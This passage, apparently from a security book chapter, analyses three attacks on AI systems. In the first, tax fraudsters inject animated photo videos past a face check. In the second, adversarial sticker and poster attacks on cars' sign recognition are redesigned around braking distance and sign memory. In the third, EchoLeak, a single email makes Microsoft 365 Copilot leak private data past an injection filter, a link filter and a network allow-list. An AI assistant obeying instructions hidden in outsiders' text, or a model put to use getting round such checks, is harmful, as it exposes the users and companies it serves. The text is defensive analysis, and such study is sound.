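Two suspects, surnamed Wu and Zhou, bought personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. During the check, a specially prepared phone sent one of these videos to the platform in place of the camera's live image. A shell company then issued false invoices to its clients.

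Prosecutors in Hongkou, a district of Shanghai, announced the charges in January 2021. By that autumn, two people had received prison sentences and fines of up to 70,000 yuan, according to Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*. The journalist 袁 (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, describes what appears to be the same case, but reports that the people who defeated the face check did it for the invoice issuers, and had helped others get past face checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps. In this account, they were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information. It is therefore unclear whether Wu and Zhou ran the invoice business themselves or sold a service to those who did.

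The seller of a false invoice earns much less than its face value. A company that buys one can claim an expense it never had and pay less tax, so the seller's fee has to be lower than the tax saved. The South China Morning Post reports only that the Shanghai group gained "millions of yuan". If the group charged 1% of face value, for example, it would have earned 5 million yuan, or less than $800,000. *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* (Chen, 2023) describes a separate case in which a gang sold false invoices to oil firms to help them reclaim value-added tax.

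Later accounts treat the invoices' face value as the amount stolen. AVID (2023) records that the pair were able to "fraudulently collect $77 million", and MITRE (2023) cites losses of more than $77 million. Raff and colleagues also call the sum fraudulently obtained and say the attackers invoiced the government, although the invoices went to the shell company's clients. The state presumably lost tax, but these accounts do not give the amount. The first English report converted the 500 million yuan to $76.2 million, so the $77 million figure probably reflects a different exchange rate.

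### Two ways to deceive a face check

Face verification tests whether a person matches one claimed identity. It usually has four steps. A phone captures a picture or short video, a liveness test estimates whether a real person is in front of the camera, and a matching model compares the face with a reference photograph, such as an identity card photo. The system then accepts or rejects the user. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studies a common design in which the phone captures the face and a trusted server verifies it.

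Let v be the video, r the reference photograph, L the liveness score and S the similarity between two faces. A simple system accepts the user if

L(v) ≥ a and S(v, r) ≥ b.

The operator chooses the thresholds a and b. Raising them keeps out more impostors but also more legitimate users, such as people in poor light or with an old photograph.

Many liveness tests require the user to nod or blink, which a printed photograph can't do. Experts knew this protection was weak before the Shanghai case became public. In Xinhua's *Beware! Waving your hands in pictures may result in fingerprint theft* (2019), Deng Huijie, a professor at Singapore Management University, warned that software could imitate such movements. He said that in his own experiment, photographs posted online had unlocked face recognition for 70% of users.

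In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a false face to the camera, for example with a mask, a printed picture or a screen. The man who wore wigs to fool ID.me used this method. The Shanghai group used an injection attack, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds video into the software behind it. Biometric Update's *Here's the newest camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition* explains that the video can be a recording, a live face swap or entirely synthetic.

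Injecting video gives the attacker more control than showing a mask or screen to the camera. A mask or screen has to look right through the phone's lens and in the room's light, and a screen can leave visible reflections or a pattern of pixels. An injected video reaches the software without these flaws.

### Whether this was an evasion attack

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue classifies the fraud as evasion. Prompt Risk DB's copy of the entry, *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, lists the step that defeated the face check as "Evade AI Model". AVID tags the case "Adversarial Example". The published accounts do not mention anyone calculating a small change to an image, the method studied in most research on evasion.

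Evasion does not require such a calculation, as the hand-cropped phishing pages showed. A better test is whether a model was wrong. In Shanghai the liveness test was wrong, because it accepted an animated photograph as a person in front of the camera. The matching model was probably right, since the photographs did show the people whose identities the criminals had bought.

If the criminals had injected a genuine recording of a victim nodding and blinking, a model that only checks whether a video shows a real, moving face would have correctly accepted it. The system's error would have been treating the recording as live footage from the phone's camera. A more robust model could not fix this, because a perfect copy of a real video contains nothing for the model to detect.

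The Shanghai videos were synthetic, so a better liveness model might have found traces of the animation. The case therefore counts as evasion in the broad sense, though the criminals delivered the videos by an ordinary manipulation of the phone. This assumes that the platform tested for liveness with a trained model. If it used fixed rules to recognise a nod or a blink, the criminals evaded those rules, and the only trained model involved may have worked correctly.

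### The price of an attack and the cases since 2025

Criminals could cheaply buy what they needed for such an attack. In 2020, a seller offered reporters 20,000 sets of photographs of people holding their identity cards for half a yuan each (颜, 闫 and 陈, *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？*, 2020). Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022) describes a gang in Hefei that charged 2 to 10 yuan for each animated video. Its customers used the videos to register SIM cards, among other things.

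Recent cases suggest a larger trade. Police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 face videos for registering fake accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). In Nanjing, a man bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform, and stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 per account. He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). Both entries are AI-generated summaries of news reports, and the OECD does not present them as its official view.

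None of these cases includes a success rate. The network produced 50,000 videos, but some may have failed. The 23 accounts are only the successes, and the entry does not record how many others the man tried. In December 2025, MITRE added a case in which injected face swaps passed liveness checks and completed an identity check under a false name. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, notes that this happened in a test environment and that the scenario came from iProov, a biometrics company. The case shows that the method could still work, but iProov sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in publicising them.

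Buyers need standardised tests to compare face-check products, and presentation attacks and injection attacks need different tests. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, covers presentation attacks. Laboratories that follow it report the share of attacks that a product wrongly accepts for each type of fake, and the share of genuine users it wrongly rejects. The second figure is needed because a product could stop every attack by rejecting everyone. For injection attacks, the European standards body CEN published a specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and ISO and IEC began work on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. A good result under ISO/IEC 30107-3 alone is no evidence that a product would have stopped the Shanghai videos.

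### What each control protects

Device attestation protects the capture step. A secure chip in the phone records which software the phone started with. The server sends a random number, and the chip returns it with the software record, signed with a key certified by the manufacturer. The server can then refuse phones with altered software, which would probably have included the one used in Shanghai. This would also block some honest users with old or modified phones, and attackers may find a flaw in software that passes the check.

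A signed camera stream protects the same step more directly. The camera, or a secure component next to it in the phone, signs the video together with the server's random number. The server rejects video with a missing or invalid signature, and the random number prevents the attacker from reusing an old recording. But the phone's hardware has to support this, and any change to the video outside the secure component, such as compression, breaks the signature.

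Neither control stops a mask or a screen in front of the camera. The phone would be genuine, the software unaltered and the signature valid, because the camera did record that scene. The liveness test still has to catch these attacks, but with injection blocked, it only has to deal with fakes that still look real when filmed.

Attempt limits protect the decision step against repeated tries, but they work poorly if the system counts tries per identity. Suppose an attacker buys the 20,000 sets of photographs and has each one animated for 2 yuan, spending 50,000 yuan in total. If the attacker tries each identity once and 1% of attempts succeed, the attacker gets 200 accounts at 250 yuan each. A limit on each phone would hinder this attacker more, particularly with attestation, which makes it harder to pass off one phone as many.

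Requiring a second factor also helps, because a false face alone is no longer enough. In 2019, Deng recommended combining biometrics with another kind of check. This works best for existing accounts, where the system can send a code to a phone number it already has on file. An attacker who opens a new account, as the Shanghai criminals did in their victims' names, can supply the number. Requiring a number registered to the victim would be safer, but the Hefei gang's videos also helped customers register SIM cards, so the same kind of attack could defeat both factors.

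In-person registration protects enrolment, the stage at which the system links a face or an account to a person. The office supplies the camera, so an applicant can't easily inject video, and a clerk would probably notice a mask or a screen. However, this control depends on honest staff and reliable records, because even a perfect matching model will accept the wrong person if the reference photograph is false. ICAC's *Eight months’ jail for beating facial recognition system* (2025) describes a foreman at a Hong Kong construction site who changed workers' registered face images to falsify attendance and obtain more than HK$250,000 in wages.

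### Replacing the face check with a key

Raff and colleagues argue that the tax platform was needlessly vulnerable because it relied on face recognition when more reliable methods existed. They would prefer to register users in person and give each a cryptographic key to prove their identity.

The private key could be stored on a smart card or a small USB device, and would never leave it. At each login, the server sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. Users could also sign each invoice this way. A photograph of the victim doesn't help an attacker, however well it is animated. There is no threshold to adjust, so the operator doesn't have to balance the risk of accepting impostors against the risk of rejecting real users. If someone steals the device, the operator can cancel the key and issue a new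 one, which isn't possible with a face that criminals have copied.

This argument is strong in the case of a tax platform, because its users are businesses and a false account can do a lot of damage. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints as a simpler improvement, but the case for them is weaker. A fingerprint check also compares a measurement with a stored record, and Deng warned that attackers could copy fingerprints from photographs of people waving.

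Raff and colleagues acknowledge that such mitigations inconvenience users and create work for the operator. If one million people each needed a 20-minute appointment, the appointments alone would take about 333,000 working hours, or roughly 200 full-time employees for a year. Registration would be harder for people who live far from an office, have a disability or are abroad. These burdens would be disproportionate for a service that lets people view a library account.

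Shanghai has kept face recognition for company registration, partly to prevent registration under stolen names. Since January 2024, applicants have used it to verify their identity through an app, even if they apply at a counter, under Shanghai Municipal Government's *关于启用新版登记注册身份验证系统的通告* (2024). People who can't verify their identity through the app may come in person with their documents or send a representative with a notarised authorisation. These alternatives don't protect against an attacker whose video passes, because they apply only when the app can't verify someone.

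A key would also not prevent other kinds of invoice fraud. A criminal can pay someone to register a company under their real name and hand over the key. In the case Chen describes, the gang hacked into the system and inflated a company's oil inventories so that the company could issue invoices for oil that did not exist. A cap on the invoices a new company may issue would limit the damage from either method, and from a fooled face check, though it would hold back some genuine companies that grow quickly.

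People also lose keys. If the platform lets them request a new one with a face check, an attacker can claim to have lost the victim's key and pass the check with a false face. Criminals already target account recovery. China Daily (2025) reports the convictions of two men who used software to get past face checks, one to unblock gaming accounts and the other to restore blocked social media accounts. In a Changsha case described in The Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*, a student reset victims' payment passwords with AI-generated face videos and authentication codes, so even a second factor did not protect them. A tax platform could require another visit to replace a lost key, or make the user wait a few days while it warns the account's owner through contact details already on file. A business that really had lost its key could not issue invoices in the meantime.

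## Traffic sign recognition and the gap between fooling a model and fooling a car

A tax platform can replace a face check with a cryptographic key, but a car has to read road signs with a camera. Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign or hang a poster beside the road, and the camera will record it. Researchers have known for years that such changes can fool a sign-reading model, but until 2023 they had hardly tested whether the changes would also make a car drive past a stop sign.

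### Why access control does little here

Logins, query limits and signatures protect channels that an operator controls, but a car manufacturer does not control the street. Although a signed camera stream could have stopped the injected videos in Shanghai, it does not protect against an altered sign, which the camera records correctly.

Road authorities can look for stickers and remove them, but an attacker does not have to touch a real sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that a model mistakes for a traffic sign but most people do not. An attacker could print them on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt.

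RP2, an influential early attack that Kevin Eykholt and others published in 2018, uses stickers to hide a stop sign from a detector. They reported a success rate of about 63.5% within 30 feet (9 metres). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on the sign reader of a commercial car in real driving. Most later work still reports component success rates, often the share of camera frames in which the model errs. For example, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a rate close to 80% for patches along the edge of a sign when the attacker knows the model. The tests used A4 prints, which are much smaller than real signs.

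### From a misread frame to the brakes

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) examines how the rest of the car's software handles the stop sign. A detector finds signs in each camera frame. A tracker links the detections across frames, so that a single bad frame doesn't add or remove a sign. The planning software then calculates where to stop, and the control software brakes.

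A typical tracker adds a sign after H detections in a row and drops it after R misses in a row. Baidu's Apollo, an industrial self-driving system, uses H = 4 and R = 6. If an attack hides a sign in half of all frames, independently, the chance that it hides the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If it hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance is 53%. With R = 40, a value from a research paper, even the stronger attack has a 1.5% chance of hiding the sign in all 40 frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real frames are not independent, and an attack that works well at one distance may hide the sign in many frames in a row.

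The attack also has to work early enough. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

to stop. With hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. The attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is closer than that. After this point, the car can't stop in time even if the detector finds the sign.

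### Published attacks in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested RP2 and two later attacks on stop signs, SIB (Yue Zhao and others, 2019) and FTE (Wei Jia and others, 2022). They printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, along the path a car would take. They measured how often the targeted model detected the sign in each of nine distance bands.

The researchers used the SVL simulator to drive a car through a virtual San Francisco, dropping detections at the measured rates. The car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner, and speed control from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. They ran each test ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs.

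The attacks were white-box, and their component success rates ranged from 5% for SIB on the detector Faster R-CNN to 71% for RP2 on YOLO v2. But at speeds where the car reliably stopped for a normal sign, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line. The tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

The 71% also overstates RP2's effect on the model. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 did not detect the normal sign either. Those five bands count as almost complete successes, although the stickers made no difference there. Between 10 and 20 metres, the model detected the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one. In the four bands where it detected the normal sign at all, RP2's average success rate was 35%.

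The researchers then redesigned RP2 and FTE for an attacker who considers the whole car. The original attacks gave equal weight to all image sizes of the sign. But a sign looks small for most of the approach and grows quickly at the end. At a constant speed, the number of frames in which it has size s is proportional to 1/s². The redesigned attacks followed this distribution and concentrated on the distances at which the car can detect the sign and still stop.

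| Attack and model | Component success rate | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

Each cell compares the original attack with the redesigned one. A dash marks a speed that the researchers left out because the car did not always stop for a normal sign. The 10% figure required a further adjustment to the attack.

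The component rates rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but the average violation rate rose from 0% to about 70%. A tracker hides an attack's effect almost completely until the attack produces enough consecutive misses at the right distance. A tester therefore can't tell from the absence of violations how close the attack is to succeeding.

When the team varied the tracker and the braking rate, violations also occurred with the original FTE attack, in 18% of runs on average at 35 mph. All of them happened with gentler braking. The car then needs about 36 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 often missed even the normal sign at that distance, so some of these violations may have had nothing to do with the attack. The researchers also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an existing adversarial pattern. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a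 redesigned one.

### Four commercial cars

Ningfei Wang's group next tested attacks on real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three speed limit signs. The researchers rebuilt the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks on two substitute models, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times.

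In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two, one with RP2 and one with SIB, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 52% for transfer to other models.

The group estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but the group tested only one model from each of four of those brands, so the real share could be much smaller.

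Attacking a car with repeated queries would be slow. The 42 passes for each car took more than two hours, or about three minutes per pass. At that pace, 1,000 queries would take 50 hours, not counting the time to print new signs. But the manufacturer can't monitor these queries, because an attacker can rent a car and test signs in private, much as Skylight tested files on its own copy of Cylance.

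### How sign memory helps and hurts

The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs for longer than a tracker would, since a tracker usually drops an object within three seconds. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had stored the sign and its position until they passed it.

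To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. Divide the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and suppose that the attack succeeds in each with probability x, independently. It then hides the sign with probability

xᵐ.

An attack that creates a false sign has to succeed in only one period. Its probability of success is

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

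If x is 50% and m is 5, the attack hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. Using a more detailed version of this calculation, Wang and colleagues estimate that RP2's white-box success rate falls from 57% to 6.6% once memory is included. For SIB, they estimate a success rate of 45% for hiding a stop sign and 88% for creating a false one.

But memory can't fully explain the results on the commercial cars. The car that the attacks fooled had this memory, and no attack worked on the one car without it.

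The low test speed also made it easier for the cars to detect the signs. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed, the last 50 metres of the approach take 22 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it in each second, the attack would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph, but about 66% at 30 mph.

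### False signs that stay in memory

The same memory makes a false sign last longer. A one-second false detection can be enough for the car to store the sign until it passes the spot. A false speed limit could last even longer. The cars displayed a new limit only after passing the sign, so a car that treats the false limit as real may keep it until another sign replaces it.

Ma and colleagues tested false signs on two production cars, which Wang and colleagues did not do with their four. Their 60-centimetre-square posters combined features of a sign with pictures such as pandas. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of passes. Between passes, the researchers had to move the car away to clear its memory. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the team's false stop sign was real.

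A detector also has to recognise a false sign from far enough away for the car to react. In a simulation, Ma and colleagues' stop sign pattern made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while patterns from earlier attacks never did. The detector recognised one of these earlier patterns, SIB, only from about 15 metres, too late to influence the car's decision. The formula for false signs therefore overstates the danger if it counts detections that come too late for the car to react.

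The 97% measures what the cars displayed, not whether they slowed down. If a car only shows the limit to the driver, the driver would probably ignore 5 km/h on a motorway. A car that adjusts its speed automatically lacks this human check, and sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision.

A manufacturer could require more detections before the car stores a sign, but this would make real signs easier to hide. If the car stored a sign only after detecting it in at least three of five periods, an attack with a 30% chance of success in each period would create a false sign 16% of the time, instead of 83% when one detection is enough. But an attack with the same chance of hiding a real sign in each period would keep the car from storing it 16% of the time, instead of 0.2%.

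Other attacks make the car mistake one real sign for another. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) considers attacks that make a speed limit appear lower or higher, or make a stop sign look like a speed limit. The effect of the car's memory on these attacks depends on which reading it keeps. If the car keeps the earliest reading, the attack has to work from far away. If a later reading of a speed limit replaces the earlier one, the attack has to work just before the car passes the sign.

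Map data could expose hidden and false signs where the map is accurate. Wang and colleagues identified 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the car combines the camera with a map for this purpose. Their tests can't show how much a map would help, because they placed the signs on the roof of a car park, where no map would include them. A map would probably help most with permanent signs, because at roadworks the car has to accept signs that are not on the map, and an attacker could imitate one.

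### Attacks on camera and lidar together

Many self-driving systems combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar can help confirm that a pedestrian or a traffic cone is in the road, but is much less useful for checking what is printed on a sign. Wang and colleagues (2023) suggest that comparing data from the two sensors could make attacks harder, though they do not consider it a fundamental defence.

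Attackers can also interfere with lidar. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes earlier attacks that remove real objects or add false points to the lidar data so that the software detects an object that isn't there. The paper combines attacks on the camera and the lidar so that the false evidence from one sensor supports that from the other.

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, tried to hide a traffic cone from both sensors. They changed its colours and moved parts of its surface by up to 10 centimetres, then inserted it digitally into recordings of real drives. They had full knowledge of the detectors and made a separate version of the cone for each.

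New colours alone hid the cone from BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar, in 23% of the cases in which it had found the normal cone. A new shape alone hid it in 60%, and both together in 81%. DeepInteraction also combines the two sensors, but new colours alone hid the cone from it every time, even though the lidar data still showed a normal cone. Whether an attacker has to fool both sensors therefore depends on how the model weights them.

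The attack also worked on BEVFormer, which uses only cameras but keeps information from earlier frames. It succeeded 71% of the time when the earlier frames showed a normal cone and only the latest one showed the altered version. The rate was 86% when the altered cone was in the earlier frames too, as it would be on a real road. Earlier frames therefore offer limited protection when the attacker has altered the object before the car approaches.

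Cui and colleagues did not build the cone or test whether a car would hit it. Their success rates are for the component alone, although it combines several sensors and frames. Planning and braking could still change the result, as they did for the stop signs.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the car

The car's normal behaviour also affects which attack works best. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a car as moving between states such as lane keeping, decelerating, passing and stopped. Suppose that an attack forces the car into a chosen next state with probability α, and that the car would otherwise enter it with probability p. The total probability is

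α + (1 − α) × p.

A fake obstacle may be enough to stop a car that tends to brake for obstacles. To stop a car that tends to drive around them, an attacker might have to fake a blockage across several lanes, even if the obstacle detectors in both cars are equally easy to fool. The best attack may start with a component that is harder to fool, if fooling it puts the car in a state from which it is easier to stop. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this only with simplified examples, and their work is still in progress.

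Ordinary system design can protect a car from an evasion attack when the attacker has to succeed many times in a row but the car needs only a brief correct reading in time to act. This can be the case when an attacker tries to hide a stop sign from a car that remembers signs it has detected. A false sign gives the attacker the advantage, because one brief success may be enough. The protection also becomes much weaker if an attack works reliably at the few distances that affect the decision to brake.

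For this reason, tests that reuse published attacks can't show how secure a car is. Once the researchers had redesigned RP2 around the braking distance, it defeated the same detector, tracker and brakes that had withstood the original attack. An attacker could do something similar without inside information. Anyone can estimate a braking distance, and Wang and colleagues discovered the sign memory by showing signs to borrowed and rented cars. A manufacturer would have to test its cars at normal speeds, with attacks designed around their tracker and memory, and record whether they stop when they should. The 28 failed combinations on commercial cars are weaker evidence of security, because the attacks predate the discovery of the memory and the cars were travelling at 5 mph.

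## EchoLeak and email assistants built on language models

Anyone can send an email to a company. Hostile emails used to do harm mainly by carrying malware or deceiving a person. Many companies now use assistants built on large language models, which read employees' mail and files to answer questions about them. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make one of these assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak private data. The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, got past a trained filter and several non-AI mitigations.

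### Text that a model treats as an instruction

A language model receives its task and the material to work on as one piece of text, called a prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text into the material, for example in a message or a document, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the model. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The article gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

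One defence is an input filter, a model trained to recognise injected instructions before the assistant reads them. Such a filter is a classifier, so rewording an injection until the filter accepts it is an evasion attack. The attacker needs a text x' for which

D(x') = "harmless" and A(x') = the attacker's task,

where D is the filter's verdict and A is what the assistant does. The second condition depends on a separate weakness, the assistant's obedience. A better filter does not make the assistant any less obedient, and an assistant that never obeyed outsiders would not need the filter.

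An attack must get past the filter and still influence the assistant, which may be difficult if the text has to be vague to pass. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved both more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters they tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Their automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which real attackers often can't. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

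Filtering is hard because an email's text alone does not determine whether it is an attack. Business emails are full of requests, and a request that is harmless when a colleague reads it can be an attack when an assistant carries it out. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections did not look harmful, and that the filters could not have caught them without many more false alarms. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the 50,000 emails a company receives each day, the assistant misses 500 legitimate messages.

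### How Copilot came to leak data

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it retrieves emails and files that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. Microsoft's filter missed the researchers' hostile email, and Copilot read it alongside private data. Gaps in the rules for Copilot's output and for network connections then let the data leave the company. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, so Aim called the attack "zero-click".

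According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's prompt, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. It could not reach files that Copilot had not loaded. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses the case from public sources, without repeating the attack, and gives no success rate.

The success rate would depend partly on whether Copilot retrieved the hostile email at all. Time helps the attacker here, because the email can wait in the mailbox. If each question has a 2% chance of retrieving it, independently, and the employee asks ten questions a day, the chance that Copilot retrieves it within 20 days is

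1 − 0.98²⁰⁰,

or about 98%. As with a false road sign, one success is enough.

Aim described EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on a widely used product of this kind. Earlier attacks usually needed the user to click a link or point the assistant to the hostile text. The underlying method was older, and the software developer Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. In his view, the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out.

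The public vulnerability register lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's copy of the record (2025) gives two severity ratings, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft and the database rated the attack equally easy, but Microsoft's overall score is higher because it includes harm beyond the flawed component and a small loss of integrity. The Proofpoint leak received a 3.7.

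Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a fix. He said the delay was partly due to the time it took to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

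Nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and stated in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cyber security agency CISA also recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025. Microsoft runs the service, so it could search its own records, but it did not explain in its statement to Fortune how it checked.

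A year later, on 4 June 2026, Microsoft published a record of another flaw, CVE-2026-42824, in the same product. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) has the same title as the EchoLeak record and also describes a flaw that lets an outsider obtain information over a network. Microsoft classifies the new flaw as command injection, which can occur even in software without a language model, so the two flaws may have different causes.

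### What each safeguard assumed

Microsoft's input filter was an AI-specific mitigation because it screened what the model read. The other safeguards were non-AI mitigations of the kind companies also use with ordinary software.

Access rights were the most basic of these mitigations. Only a company's own staff could use its Copilot, and Copilot could read only what the current user was allowed to read. This protects data if the assistant acts only for that user. With EchoLeak, Copilot broke no access rule, because the user was entitled to see the files it read, but it used them for an outsider who had never logged in.

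Reddy and Gujral assume that the affected companies also had ordinary mail security, such as spam filters. The hostile email contained only text, so scanners had no malware to find. Mail scanners protect computers from malicious files and people from fraud, and their designers had little reason to consider an AI assistant that might carry out any instruction in a message.

A separate filter removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers if the links were in a form it recognised. This may be enough when a model includes an unwanted link by accident. But an attacker who controls the answer can look for a form the filter misses, and Aim's researchers found one.

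The network rule was a content security policy, which limits the addresses a browser may load a page's content from. It did not depend on the model's behavior, and it blocked the leak until the researchers found an approved address that could pass data on to an outsider. The mistake was in the list of approved addresses, and a stricter list could have stopped the leak even though every earlier safeguard had failed.

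The employee, the last possible safeguard, was unlikely to stop the attack because it required no click and the answer did not show that Copilot had followed instructions from an email.

EchoLeak also shows a limit of defence in depth. Suppose an attack has to pass three controls, each of which lets through one in ten variants, and the attacker can vary the part of the attack aimed at each control separately. An attacker who sees only whether the whole attack worked needs about

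10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

attempts on average. An attacker who can see which control stopped the attack can solve them one at a time, which takes about

10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

The timeline in Reddy and Gujral lists a separate solution for each safeguard, which suggests that Aim's researchers worked this way. They could study Copilot for months before sending a victim anything. Unlike Skylight in its work on Cylance, they were studying a service that the vendor ran and could have monitored.

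Companies had stronger options available. According to Aim Security, they could set Copilot to ignore external emails or use labels to protect sensitive data, but the default settings probably left most companies exposed. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, yet their table of mitigations marks a similar measure as failing to stop the final leak. The table is theoretical, and the text is more convincing because a model can't follow instructions in an email it never reads.

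Marking external text as untrusted and telling the model not to obey it is a much weaker defence, because it works only if the model follows that instruction. Nasr and colleagues tested one such defence, Spotlighting. Standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

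Programmers have a reliable defence against SQL injection, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed command with blanks, and separately sends the text a user typed into a form. The database puts the text into the blanks and never interprets it as a command, even if it contains SQL.

David C argues that no such fix exists for prompt injection, because a language model does not separate data from instructions. It repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or mark which text is data, but in his view these measures only add a distinction that the technology itself does not make. He thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

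David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the attacker and misuses them on the attacker's behalf, as Copilot did. Programmers can usually correct an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk from a language model and limit the damage. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

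His argument explains why current models offer no guarantee, but it does not predict how often attacks will succeed or rule out a different kind of model. Gruss agrees that mixing trusted and untrusted text is the basic flaw, but he is more hopeful about a remedy. He told Goldman that it could come from models that better distinguish instructions from data or from mandatory controls in the surrounding software. The adaptive tests support David C's caution about the defences available in 2025.

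David C warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and against filters that block known phrases, since attackers can always rephrase. Aim Security, which found EchoLeak, sells a "real-time guardrail" that it says could protect all assistants of this kind. That claim needs to be tested against attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

Monitoring can help because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigating any calls that fail. OWASP advises operators to record which documents the system added to each prompt, so investigators can trace an injection to its source. It also warns that an assistant may keep acting during an investigation, so operators need a way to cut off its access that does not depend on the assistant.

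David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had adequate protection. Safer defaults became standard only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies are repeating this pattern by adding language models to most of their software before they have dealt with prompt injection.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

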